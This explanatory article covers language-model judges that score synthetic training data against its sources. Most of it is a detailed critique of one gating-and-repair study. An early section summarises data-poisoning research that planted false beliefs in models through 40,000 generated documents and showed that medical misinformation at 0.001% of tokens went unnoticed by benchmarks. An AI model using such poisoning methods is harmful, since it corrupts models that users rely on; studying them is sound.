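# Using a language model to score and regenerate synthetic training data for factual faithfulness

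## Synthetic training data, faithfulness and the judge loop

Synthetic training data is text that a language model, the generator, writes and that developers then use to train a model, sometimes a later version of the generator. Generators sometimes make things up. For example, a question-and-answer pair based on an encyclopedia article may include a date that isn't in the article. One remedy is a loop in which a second model, the judge, scores each item against its source. Developers prompt or train the judge to score text against stated criteria. Items with low scores go back for rewriting or regeneration, and the judge scores them again.

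### Why developers train on generated text

The plainest reason to use synthetic data is that good human text for pretraining is running short. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large amount of text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) estimate that the human text available to the next generation of frontier models is about a tenth of what their training could use. Generated text already fills much of the gap. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity family of open-weight models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) produced a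 rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus with no human text, generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025) write in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* that cost, privacy and control also matter. In one comparison from their survey, having people label 3,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative cost between $221 and $300, while generating as many labeled examples with GPT-3 cost $14.37. But a classifier trained on 6,000 generated examples reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on the 3,000 human-labeled sentences.

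### How a model learns an invented statement

Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in the text, with no signal for whether the text is true. It therefore reinforces an invented dosage just as much as a correct one.

A model trained on many documents that repeat a falsehood can come to use it as fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all treated one false claim as true, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The resulting models applied such claims in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly maintained them when a second model argued the opposite over four turns. They held less firmly to blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

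Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that replacing just 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. These models still matched models trained on the unaltered data on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

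In both experiments the researchers planted the errors on purpose. A careless generator instead scatters many unrelated errors, each perhaps only once, and a single wrong date may well leave no trace in the trained model. But the generator may also affect the trained model in a more general way. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), a study of "student" models trained to imitate "teacher" models, hypothesizes that a teacher's tendency to guess confidently when unsure passes to the student and causes it to hallucinate. This hypothesis is an interpretation of failed outputs and still needs a direct test.

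Yu and Xiong come closer to measuring the effect of ordinary generator errors. They had a generator with about one billion parameters turn web documents into question-and-answer pairs and similar formats, and a judge rated only 34.8% of the results faithful to their documents. After they trained the generator with the judge's verdict as one of its rewards, 96.1% were rated faithful. They then trained a 400-million-parameter model on the output of generators with and without that reward. Synthetic text from the generator with the reward closed 79% of the accuracy gap between a model trained repeatedly on scarce human text and one trained on plenty of fresh text, compared with 39% without the reward.

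There are reasons to treat this result with caution. The generator was tiny by current standards. The same judge supplied the reward and measured the 96.1%, although a separate check on named entities moved in the same direction. Dropping a different reward, for general writing quality, hurt even more (26%). The study also measured accuracy on general benchmarks, not the number of hallucinations.

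### Faithful and true

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, even if that source is wrong, while factuality is agreement with the world, even on matters the source doesn't mention.

A generated text can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source, or the reverse. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never gives the year, so the detail is factual but unfaithful. Conversely, if a baking page wrongly gives 450°F as the normal temperature for cakes, a generated answer that repeats the number is faithful but false.

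"Hallucination" can mean a statement that the source does not support or a statement that is false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the first sense, so a correct statement still counts as a hallucination if the supplied context does not support it. A reported hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which sense the researchers measured.

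A judge that sees only the source can test only faithfulness. It would remove "2016" because the source doesn't mention it and accept 450°F because the source does, so whoever picks the sources has to make sure they are accurate. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may include outside knowledge if it is correct. But more than 90% of the added material in the summaries they examined was wrong, so a strict rule would have removed little correct information. Current models contain much more knowledge and presumably add more that is true. The strict rule still has some merit for training data, because nobody has checked the additions.

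### The loop, step by step

Implementations vary, but a full version runs like this:

1. Draw a passage from a source collection.
2. Have the generator write an item from it, such as a question with its answer.
3. Split the item into atomic claims, single factual statements that a checker can test alone.
4. Score each claim against the source. A judge that checks single claims is a verifier, and it should preferably read the exact passage that the generator read.
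5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the item and compare it with a threshold, the score below which the item gets flagged. This pass-or-fail check is the gate to the training set.
6. If the item fails, rewrite it with the failed claims in view, or generate a new one from the same passage.
7. Score the new version the same way.
8. Stop when the item passes or after a set number of tries, and throw out whatever still fails.

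The usual score comes from *FActScore* (2023), a method for evaluating long generated texts:

score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the item

*MiniCheck* (2024), the paper behind a small fact-checking model of the same name, includes an example whose source text has one speaker reporting that airlines blame factors beyond their control, such as weather and labor problems. Another speaker accepts the excuse for weather but not for labor. The generated sentence says that airlines call both beyond their control and that experts disagree. It contains four claims: airlines say this about weather, airlines say it about labor, experts dispute it for weather, and experts dispute it for labor. The source supports three of the four, but not the claim that experts dispute the weather excuse, so the item scores 0.75 and fails at a threshold of 0.8. If a rewrite said that the expert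 accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it for labor, the source would support all four claims, and the item would pass with a score of 1.0.

Step 4 contains a second, implicit threshold. Verifiers often return a number for each claim rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cutoff for counting a claim as supported. *MiniCheck* sets it at 0.5.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, states the assumptions behind the scoring: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Equal weighting is the awkward assumption for training data, because a wrong dose lowers an item's score only as much as a wrong publication year.

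A fixed threshold on the average score also allows more errors in longer items. At a threshold of 0.8, an item with four claims passes only if all four do, while an item with ten claims can pass with two invented ones. A stricter method is to score each item by its worst claim, so that a single failed claim is enough to reject it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) illustrates the difference with a three-sentence summary containing one error, for which the average is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.

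The score also doesn't account for omissions, so a rewriter can reach 1.0 by deleting every claim the judge marked as unsupported. A developer who cares about coverage has to check it separately.

### Whole texts or single claims, discarding or regenerating

Many judges give one rating to the whole text instead of splitting it into claims, and this sometimes works better. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges answers that contained only half of what a reference answer contained. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of them as incomplete when it checked the answer claim by claim, 46.5% when it used a whole-answer rubric, and 87% when it split the reference instead and looked for each piece in the answer. Claim-by-claim checking can miss omissions because it examines only the claims the answer makes. On answers that contradicted the reference,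 it was at least as accurate as the rubric with all four judge models. Contradictions are a bigger concern than omissions when filtering training data, which favors splitting the item into claims.

The gain in accuracy is small, though. *MiniCheck* found that splitting raised GPT-4's score on a fact-checking benchmark from 75.3 to 75.6, while splitting generally multiplied checking costs by two to four. The splitting seems dependable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misstated the original text and that the splitter had missed three others. The better reason to check individual claims is that a failed claim gives the rewriter something specific to fix, unlike a rating of 3 out of 5.

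A failed item can be discarded, regenerated or rewritten. Discarding it is simple but lowers the yield, the share of generated items that end up in the training set. The loss is probably uneven, because passages that are hard to restate faithfully will fail most often. Regenerating or rewriting saves some failed items but takes more model calls. Rewriting can also introduce new errors, known as correction harm, as when a reviser fixes a date but garbles a name. The second scoring should therefore cover the whole item, not just the repaired claim.

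### A short history

The loop's components were developed before they were applied to training data. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues found that entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, tracked human faithfulness ratings better than measures of word overlap did. Small specialized fact-checkers grew out of that work. The best model in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and was trained partly on synthetic data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences together, then wrote versions that left out one of the two and no longer supported the fact. On a benchmark of ten datasets, the model scored 74.7 in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims), against 75.3 for GPT-4. Running the test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Developers also began prompting large general-purpose models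 as judges, which needs no special training, and using self-revision, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own draft. Cherif (2026) notes in *HalluScan* that a model that lacked the knowledge to answer correctly is unlikely to find it by reflecting. Giving the reviser the source partly solves this problem, since the source may contain the missing fact.

### Measuring the judge

A judge can be worse than useless. When Cherif tested detection methods on answers from small models, the prompted judge tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. So developers compare a judge's flags with human labels before relying on its gate. Suppose human reviewers have labeled 100 items and found 20 faulty:

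| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 15 | 10 |
| Judge passes | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of faulty items that get flagged, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Low precision wastes good items and rewriting effort, while low recall lets errors into the training set. The residual rate is the share of accepted items that are still faulty, here 5 of 75, or about 0.07.

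The judge and reviewers agree on 85 of the 100 items, but a judge that passed everything would still agree with the reviewers on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side flags items. The judge flags 25% of items and the reviewers 20%, so by chance both would flag 5% (0.25 × 0.20) and both would pass 60% (0.75 × 0.80), for an expected agreement of 0.65. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a judge that passes everything gets 0.

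All of these figures treat the human labels as correct, but human reviewers apparently pass a summary when most of it is faithful. Zhang and colleagues compared whole-summary human labels on four benchmarks with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five judge models. The human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the minimum for all five judges on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. A reviewer then reread the sources for summaries that humans had passed but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence, and confirmed between 50% and 89% of those flagged sentences as unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms are therefore errors that the human raters passed.

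## A controlled test of gating and repair on generated question-answer pairs

Since human raters miss errors, another way to measure a gate is to plant faults in the data and count how many it flags. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, did this with question-answer pairs that small models had written from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. They also compared three ways of treating a pair that fails: discard it, retry the same prompt, or diagnose the failure and repair it. They report that repair produced 42% more accepted pairs than discarding and, with the largest generator, caught 89.3% of the planted faults, against 48.7% for retrying. The gain in yield is sound, but the two catch rates seem to come from different points in the pipeline, so comparing them tells us little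 about repair.

### Generators, planted faults and gates

The source collection had 1,500 passages, 500 from each of the three fields. The generators were three models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each generator wrote three pairs per passage for each of two training variants, for a maximum of 9,000 pairs per generator. Removing malformed output left between 7,812 and 8,433 pairs per generator.

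About 20% of the pairs carried a planted fault of one of four kinds:

- **Contradiction:** the answer conflicts with the passage.
- **Parametric drift:** the answer comes from the model's memory and not from the passage.
- **Domain mismatch:** the text doesn't suit the field of the passage.
- **Instruction quality:** the question itself is poor or ambiguous.

Every pair had to pass two gates. For the hallucination gate, the judge reads the question, the answer and the passage. A second paper by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describes CuratorKIT, the software library used in the experiment, and lists four criteria for this judge. The answer should be factually accurate, be based on the passage, not contradict it, and not add material from the model's memory. The first criterion concerns factuality and the other three concern faithfulness, so they conflict when the passage contains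 an error. The judge lists the supported and unsupported claims and gives a grounding score from 0 to 1. The threshold in the experiment was 0.8.

For the reward gate, the judge is given only the question and the answer. It rates qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the average must be at least 0.7 for the pair to pass. The paper reports no results at other thresholds for either gate.

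The judge always reads the same passage the generator read, because the library stores it with each question-answer pair when the pair is generated. The paper calls this provenance and notes that common tools for synthetic data keep no such record, so a later check has to search the collection for a relevant passage and may find a similar but wrong one. Storing the passage takes few resources, so it is easy to justify even if the benefit is small.

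The examples in the released version of *CuratorKIT* set both thresholds to 0.7. By default, a pair fails if the software can't parse the judge's output, which happens often with small judges. The generator also judges its own output unless the user names a separate judge, even though the library paper warns that models score their own answers leniently.

### How a failed pair gets repaired

A pair that fails the hallucination gate goes through a fixed series of attempts, and the grounding score decides their order. Below 0.5, the authors assume that the generator ignored the passage. The sequence is then:

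1. Write a new answer under a strict prompt that allows only what the passage supports.
2. If that fails, regenerate at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is.
3. If those fail too, write a new question from the passage, with a new answer.

When an answer scores 0.5 or above, the authors assume it was an unlucky sample, so they try the temperature sweep first. The first version to pass the hallucination gate moves on to the reward gate. If a contract requires 30 days' notice but the answer says 60, a score of 0.3 from the judge triggers the strict prompt, and the new answer may correctly say 30.

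A pair that fails the reward gate gets one rewrite. The judge identifies the lowest-scoring quality and describes the weakness, and the generator rewrites the answer to improve that quality. The new version goes through the reward gate again and is discarded if it fails.

The hallucination branch does little actual diagnosis. One number sets the order of the repair attempts, and the software then assigns a diagnosis based on which attempt worked. If the strict prompt succeeds, for example, the software records the failure as reliance on prior knowledge. The judge has already listed the unsupported claims, but the library's templates for these repairs include only the passage and the question, so the generator isn't told which claim failed. One setting in the temperature sweep, 0.7, is the same as in the original generation, so that attempt is an ordinary retry.

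The reward branch has a more serious gap. A rewritten answer goes back to the reward gate but not to the hallucination gate, and the reward judge isn't given the passage. The paper states that the rewriter leaves the factual claims unchanged, but no step checks this, and asking a small model for more depth or helpfulness might lead it to add new claims. With the 8B generator, 1,555 of the 7,114 accepted pairs (22%) were rewritten this way after their last faithfulness check.

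The plain-retry arm has no such loophole, because every new answer must pass both gates. The generator retries up to five times, each time writing a new answer from the original prompt.

### How well the judges recognize faithful text

The planted faults show whether a gate reacts to deliberate errors. To test the judges on errors people made naturally, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 3,507 replies from the dialogue dataset *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022). *FaithDial* started from conversations in which one person was supposed to answer another from a snippet of Wikipedia, but people often added things the snippet didn't support. For example, one person was asked about surfing and given a snippet that only defines the sport, and replied that they absolutely love to surf. Trained crowd workers labeled the replies and rewrote the unfaithful ones. Only 20.9% of the original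 replies were faithful.

The test covered the study's gate with the exact snippet, the same gate with a snippet found by search, a single score for the whole reply, the reward score alone, and two published scoring methods.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, give the judge a task description and criteria, have it write out its own evaluation steps, and then ask for a rating, typically from 1 to 5. Models tend to give the same whole number again and again, so the final score weights each possible rating by the probability the model assigns to it:

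score = Σ p(rating) × rating

A judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 thus gives 4.4.

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) replace the rating with a list of yes-or-no questions and use the share of "yes" answers as the score, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. They argue that rating scales have no clear boundaries between neighboring points, and that different judge models draw them in different places. Across 12 judge models scoring summaries, the checklist raised agreement between the models from 0.19 to 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

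The judges in the FaithDial test were Qwen models with 14, 27 and 35 billion parameters. These are the results for the smallest and the largest:

| Scoring method | Precision, 14B | Recall, 14B | Precision, 35B | Recall, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study's gate, exact source | 0.357 | 0.803 | 0.588 | 0.642 |
| Study's gate, retrieved source | 0.388 | 0.759 | 0.566 | 0.615 |
| Whole-text score | 0.335 | 0.903 | 0.479 | 0.799 |
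| Reward score only | 0.214 | 0.454 | 0.272 | 0.140 |
| G-Eval, exact source | 0.291 | 0.981 | 0.331 | 0.937 |
| CheckEval, exact source | 0.424 | 0.857 | 0.695 | 0.651 |

Precision and recall here describe the replies that pass, although they usually describe the ones that are flagged. Recall is the share of faithful replies that pass, and precision is the share of passed replies that are faithful. I infer this from the paper's statement that reward-only scoring lets through 14% to 45% of the faithful replies, since those are also its recall figures.

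The reported precision and recall confirm this reading. The share of replies that pass equals the share of positives times recall divided by precision. Since it can't exceed 100%, the share of positives can't exceed precision divided by recall. For G-Eval with the 14B judge, that limit is 0.291 ÷ 0.981, or about 30% of the replies. Faithful replies, at around 21%, are within the limit, but unfaithful replies exceed it.

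A precision of 0.588 therefore means that about 41% of the replies accepted by the study's gate, with its largest judge, were unfaithful. That share is high partly because most of the replies the gate screened were unfaithful. If 20.9% of the test replies were faithful, the gate passed 64% of those and about 12% of the others. At the same rates, if 80% of a batch were faithful before gating, around 4% of the accepted items would be unfaithful. With the 14B judge, which ran nearly all the repair experiments, the gate passed about 38% of the unfaithful replies, and around 11% of the items accepted from the same batch would be unfaithful. These conversions are rough because errors in small talk may be easier or harder to spot than errors about contracts.

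Using the exact source snippet instead of a retrieved one brought little benefit. With the 35B judge, the study's gate had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) of 0.614 with the exact snippet and 0.590 with the retrieved one. With the 14B judge, the retrieved snippet did slightly better (0.514 against 0.494). G-Eval and CheckEval scored higher with the exact source at every judge size, by between 0.004 and 0.055. FaithDial may understate the advantage of the exact source because its snippets average only 27 tokens and cover many topics, so a search should usually find the right one. Finding the right source would be harder in a collection of near-identical contracts.

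Splitting the reply into claims didn't help much either. The whole-text score reached 0.599 with the 35B judge, close to the gate's 0.614, but it passed more of both the faithful and the unfaithful replies.

Without a source, the reward score was no use for judging faithfulness. With the 14B judge, it passed 45% of the faithful replies and, by the same conversion as above, about 44% of all replies, so it hardly distinguished faithful replies from unfaithful ones. The paper describes this as rejecting too many faithful replies, but the larger judges rejected nearly everything.

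CheckEval did better than the study's own gate with all three judges. With the 35B judge it had higher precision and slightly higher recall, and its F1 of 0.686 with the 27B judge was the best result in the test. The rest of the experiment used the study's own gate, which therefore wasn't the best one available. G-Eval, tested only with a cutoff of 0.5, let almost everything through, and a stricter cutoff might have made it more useful.

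### What each gate rejected

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the two gates reject largely different generated pairs and that a developer needs both. The overlap between the gates, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of pairs that both reject divided by the number that at least one rejects), ranged from 0.23 to 0.32.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index is bound to be low when one gate rejects far more pairs than the other. With the 35B judge and the 8B generator, the reward gate rejected 54% of all pairs, the hallucination gate rejected 26%, and both rejected 18%. The reward gate therefore rejected about two-thirds of the pairs that the hallucination gate rejected, compared with 54% of pairs overall. Only 8.5% of pairs failed the hallucination gate alone, but a developer with only a reward gate would still have trained on those roughly 680 pairs. The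 practical advice therefore still holds, even if "largely disjoint" is too strong.

The share of planted faults that the gates caught depended heavily on the kind of fault and on the generator. With the 14B judge and no repair, the figures were:

| Planted fault | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 20.3% | 82.3% | 89.0% |
| Parametric drift | 17.3% | 47.6% | 77.1% |
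| Domain mismatch | 26.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Instruction quality | 23.8% | 34.2% | 42.4% |

These figures probably describe the hallucination gate alone. The retry arm can reject only pairs that a gate flagged at the start, because pairs that pass both gates are never retried. At 1.7B, that arm rejected 53.5% of the planted faults, so the two gates together must have flagged at least that share, which is far more than any figure in the 1.7B column.

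Contradictions are easy to catch because the judge can compare the answer with the passage. Badly written questions are harder to catch because their answers can still be faithful to the passage. The 35B judge was no better at catching them and found only 28.1% of the bad questions from the 8B generator.

The catch rate for contradictions falls from 89% at 8B to 20% at 1.7B, although one would expect a judge to catch them about equally well regardless of their source. The gate's overall rejection rate helps explain the drop. At 1.7B, the hallucination gate rejected 19.8% of all pairs, planted or not, so it flagged the planted faults about as often as everything else. At 8B, it rejected 24.8% of all pairs but 77% to 89% of three kinds of planted fault.

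Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows how misleading recall can be without this comparison. Mohammadi planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent and gave a 14B judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. Its recall on them still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it flagged the clean originals just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report a flag rate for clean originals, but the rate for pairs without a planted fault is a fair substitute. For both gates together, the difference is 27 percentage points at 1.7B and 60 at 8B.

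The small generator may have failed to write the faults it was supposed to write, or its ordinary answers may have been so poor that the planted faults didn't stand out. Only inspecting the pairs would settle this, and the paper reports no check that the planted faults were present.

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a model write wrong answers in Turkish, but a shared setting cut them off after five tokens. One judge then picked the right answer 32 percentage points less often than in English. The gap held when he went from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. None of his statistical checks revealed the truncation, which he found only when he read the raw text. He therefore recommends reading 15 to 20 items per condition before computing anything. He also recommends planting faults mechanically where possible, for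 instance by swapping a number, because a simple comparison with the original then proves that the fault exists.

### What repair added

With the 14B judge, discarding every failed pair left 14,047 pairs across the three generators. Repair raised this to 19,940, a gain of 42%. The gain was 24% for the 1.7B generator, 48% for the 4B and 53% for the 8B, which makes sense because a better generator is more likely to get the answer right on another attempt.

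Plain retry also helped. Its pass rates of 68% to 74% imply about 17,350 accepted pairs, 24% more than discarding. Retrying without any diagnosis therefore achieved more than half of the gain from repair. Some of the rest may come from the repair arm's looser acceptance rule, which let a pair pass the hallucination gate with one version of the answer and the reward gate with another.

The 8B counts show where the extra pairs came from:

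- Of 8,039 pairs, 1,993 failed the hallucination gate.
- The repair attempts got 1,839 of those (92%) past the hallucination gate. About half of them, 910, then passed the reward gate as well.
- The other 929 joined 1,397 pairs that had passed the hallucination gate at once but failed the reward gate. The single rewrite rescued 1,555 of these 2,326.
- In the end 925 pairs dropped out, only 154 of them because of the hallucination gate.

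So fewer than 2% of the pairs were ultimately discarded for hallucination, although about a fifth had planted faults and the gate had flagged most of those. Either the repairs fixed nearly all of the flagged pairs, or some bad answers passed on a later attempt, since each new attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

This brings us to the headline comparison. For each arm, the authors report the share of planted faults that it caught and the share of other pairs that it rejected. For repair at 8B the figures are 89.3% and 29.3%. With 20% of pairs planted, the overall rejection rate should be:

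0.20 × 89.3% + 0.80 × 29.3% = 41.3%

But repair at 8B accepted 88.5% of the pairs and rejected only 11.5%. No planted share can reconcile these numbers, because the overall rejection rate must lie between 29.3% and 89.3%. The 41.3% is close to the 42.2% of pairs that failed at least one gate on the first pass, before any repair. The same calculation for plain retry gives 27.4%, which is close to that arm's final rejection rate of 27.8%.

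The pattern holds for all three generators:

| Generator and arm | Planted faults caught | Other pairs rejected | Implied overall rejection | Failed first pass | Rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, repair | 67.0% | 39.6% | 45.1% | 42.1% | 28.4% |
| 4B, repair | 81.2% | 32.4% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 14.2% |
| 8B, repair | 89.3% | 29.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 11.5% |
| 1.7B, retry | 53.5% | 29.5% | 34.3% | 42.1% | 31.6% |
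| 4B, retry | 40.4% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 42.2% | 26.4% |
| 8B, retry | 48.7% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 42.2% | 27.8% |

The fit is looser at 1.7B, but there is a way to check that too. Suppose the repair figures are first-pass flags and the retry figures are final rejections. One can then solve for the planted share in each arm separately, and the two arms should agree. They do: both give about 9% at 1.7B, 20% at 4B and 21% at 8B. (A planted share of 9% at 1.7B would also fit with a small model that often botched the faults it was asked to write.)

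This is an inference from published totals, and there may be another explanation that the totals don't show. If the inference is right, the 89.3% measures only the gates before repair. The retry arm used the same gates and judge, so it presumably flagged about as many planted faults on its first pass.

If the two arms were measured the same way, their order might even be reversed. The 8B set had roughly 1,720 planted faults, and the repair arm finally rejected 925 pairs of any kind, so it rejected at most 54% of the planted ones. If it rescued planted and other pairs equally often, it rejected about 24% of the planted ones, half the 48.7% for plain retry.

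A lower figure wouldn't necessarily be bad, because a pair should pass if the generator has replaced a planted contradiction with a correct answer. The authors argue that repair "correctly fails to fix genuine injections", but that's hard to reconcile with a 92% rescue rate at the hallucination gate. The study doesn't report the most important number, which is how many accepted pairs still contain an unsupported statement. The authors could have estimated it by having people read a few hundred accepted pairs without knowing which arm each came from.

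Two experiments from other fields suggest that targeted repair can beat plain retry, though the margin varies a lot. *Anvil* (2026), a study of training data for spatial reasoning, gave both methods the same 885 rejected items and one attempt at each. Feedback that named the failure recovered 111 correct items, while a generic retry recovered 11. In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026), which generated tasks for simulated robots, resampling already saved 96.5% of candidates. Repair raised this only to 97.2%, and each saved task took 8% longer. Diagnosing the failure seems to help less when a plain retry usually works. The feedback in *Anvil* also told the generator what was wrong, which the hallucination branch of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' pipeline doesn't allow.

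### What the trained models gained

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4B Qwen3 model on each version of the data, generally with about 3,000 pairs, and tested it on 1,400 new questions. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the wording of an answer and the wording of a reference answer:

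| Generator | Unfiltered | Hallucination gate | Reward gate | Both gates | Both gates and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.523 | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4B | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| 8B | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

Generator size mattered most. Unfiltered data from the 8B model beat every version of the data from the smaller models. Filtering through both gates added 0.016 to the score for the 1.7B generator and only 0.003 for the other two. According to the paper, differences of up to 0.010 could be noise. It reports a single score for each version, without intervals.

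With the 8B generator, the model trained on repaired data had a ROUGE-L score 0.018 below the one trained on filtered data and 0.015 below the one trained on unfiltered data, eliminating the 8B generator's advantage over the 4B one. About a third of the accepted pairs were repaired or rewritten, and the authors suggest that these pairs differ in structure from the generator's normal output. But ROUGE-L penalizes any change in style, so if the rewrites made answers longer, the score would fall even if every added word were true. These results still give a developer with a strong generator no reason to use repair, which can take up to six sequential model calls per item.

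The study's faithfulness measure is BERTScore, which compares the embeddings (numerical representations) of the words in the model's answer and the source passage. The model trained on repaired 1.7B data had the highest score, 0.868, compared with 0.854 for unfiltered data. But BERTScore rewards similarity, so an answer that changes "30 days" to "60 days" can still score high.

Liu and colleagues compared BERTScore with human judgments of factual consistency on two sets of news summaries. Its rank correlation with those judgments was 0.51 on the set where summaries mostly copy phrases from the article, and 0.01 on the set where they rephrase it. The models in this experiment answer questions in their own words, so a BERTScore difference of 0.014 is very weak evidence about whether they make things up.

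All the generators, judges and trained models also came from the Qwen family, so the judges may have scored answers that resembled their own too highly. In a possible example of this bias, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones even when human raters preferred the human-written ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list the use of a single family as a limitation and call for replication with others.

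The unfiltered results also give reason to doubt the measures. If the unfiltered sets kept their share of planted faults, about 600 of the 3,000 raw 8B examples used for training were deliberately flawed. The model trained on this data still scored within 0.003 of the filtered version on ROUGE-L and within 0.002 on "faithfulness". It seems more likely that both scores fail to measure the kind of harm flawed examples do than that 600 of them do a 4B model no harm.

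## Pipelines that regenerate from the judge's written feedback

In some pipelines, the judge returns an instruction along with the score, such as "change 60 days to 30 to match the contract", and the generator rewrites the text with that instruction in its prompt. The repair prompts of Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't include the judge's criticism.

When a judge's feedback guides the regeneration, the same judge's approval of the final text is weaker evidence of quality. Most pipelines with a well-described feedback loop check whether a text fits a label, meets a list of criteria or reads better than the previous draft, not whether it is faithful.

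### A score, a threshold and an instruction

In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) used such a loop at the bank Capital One to write training data for classifiers that detect harmful prompts to chatbots. The generator starts from an existing prompt with a label, such as "illegal activities", and writes four variations, for example in another tone or with spelling mistakes. An embedding model checks that each variation's similarity to the original is at most 0.85. The judge then gives one score from 0 to 100 for whether the original label still fits, and another for whether the variation makes one of the permitted changes. Both scores must reach 90.

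For each score below 90, the judge writes an instruction for the next attempt. The generator then tries again using that instruction, the reason for the failure and its own rejected text, for up to five cycles. In one example, a variation scored 70 for its changes because it hardly differed from the original. The generator rewrote it from the judge's instruction, and the next version passed every check. Most of the successful variations passed in the first cycle, and later cycles fixed a smaller share of the remaining failures. The pipeline produced about three valid variations per original, out of four requested.

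The judge's prompt states the cutoff of 90 and asks for an instruction whenever a score falls below it. The judge is therefore likely to give 90 or more to any text it is about to pass, and the score may carry little more information than a yes or no. A developer also can't use the stored scores to find a better cutoff, because a different cutoff would have changed the prompt and possibly the scores.

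Rad and colleagues compared the checked variations with an equal number of unchecked ones. They trained two classifiers on each kind of data and tested them on two benchmarks. F1 scores were 0.01 to 0.05 higher with the checked data. In one of the four comparisons, adding unchecked variations lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.63.

That is decent evidence for having a gate, but it doesn't show whether the written instructions help. The experiment had no arm that only discarded failures and none that retried without feedback, so the whole gain could come from discarding bad items. The significance tests compare the full pipeline with the original data, and the 0.01 could easily be noise.

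### Long lists of criteria

In *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols*, Amiruddin adds an item to the data set only after it passes nine checks. One check covers factuality, and another covers whether the numbers agree with the evidence. The rest cover matters such as format, structure, tone and overlap with existing material. When an item fails a check, the judge writes instructions for repairing it.

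The pipeline also stores every score, every repair and the version of the judge. This record may be the most useful part, because a developer who later finds that one version of the judge missed wrong numbers can look up which items that version admitted. Amiruddin reports that the resulting data agree better with human raters than unfiltered or once-filtered data do, but the abstract gives no figures.

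Running nine checks in a row rejects a lot of good text. If each check wrongly fails 5% of sound items, independently of the others, only 63% of sound items pass all nine the first time (0.95⁹), so some form of repair is almost unavoidable. The nine checks protect against hallucination less than their number suggests, because an invented date has to pass only the one or two that test facts.

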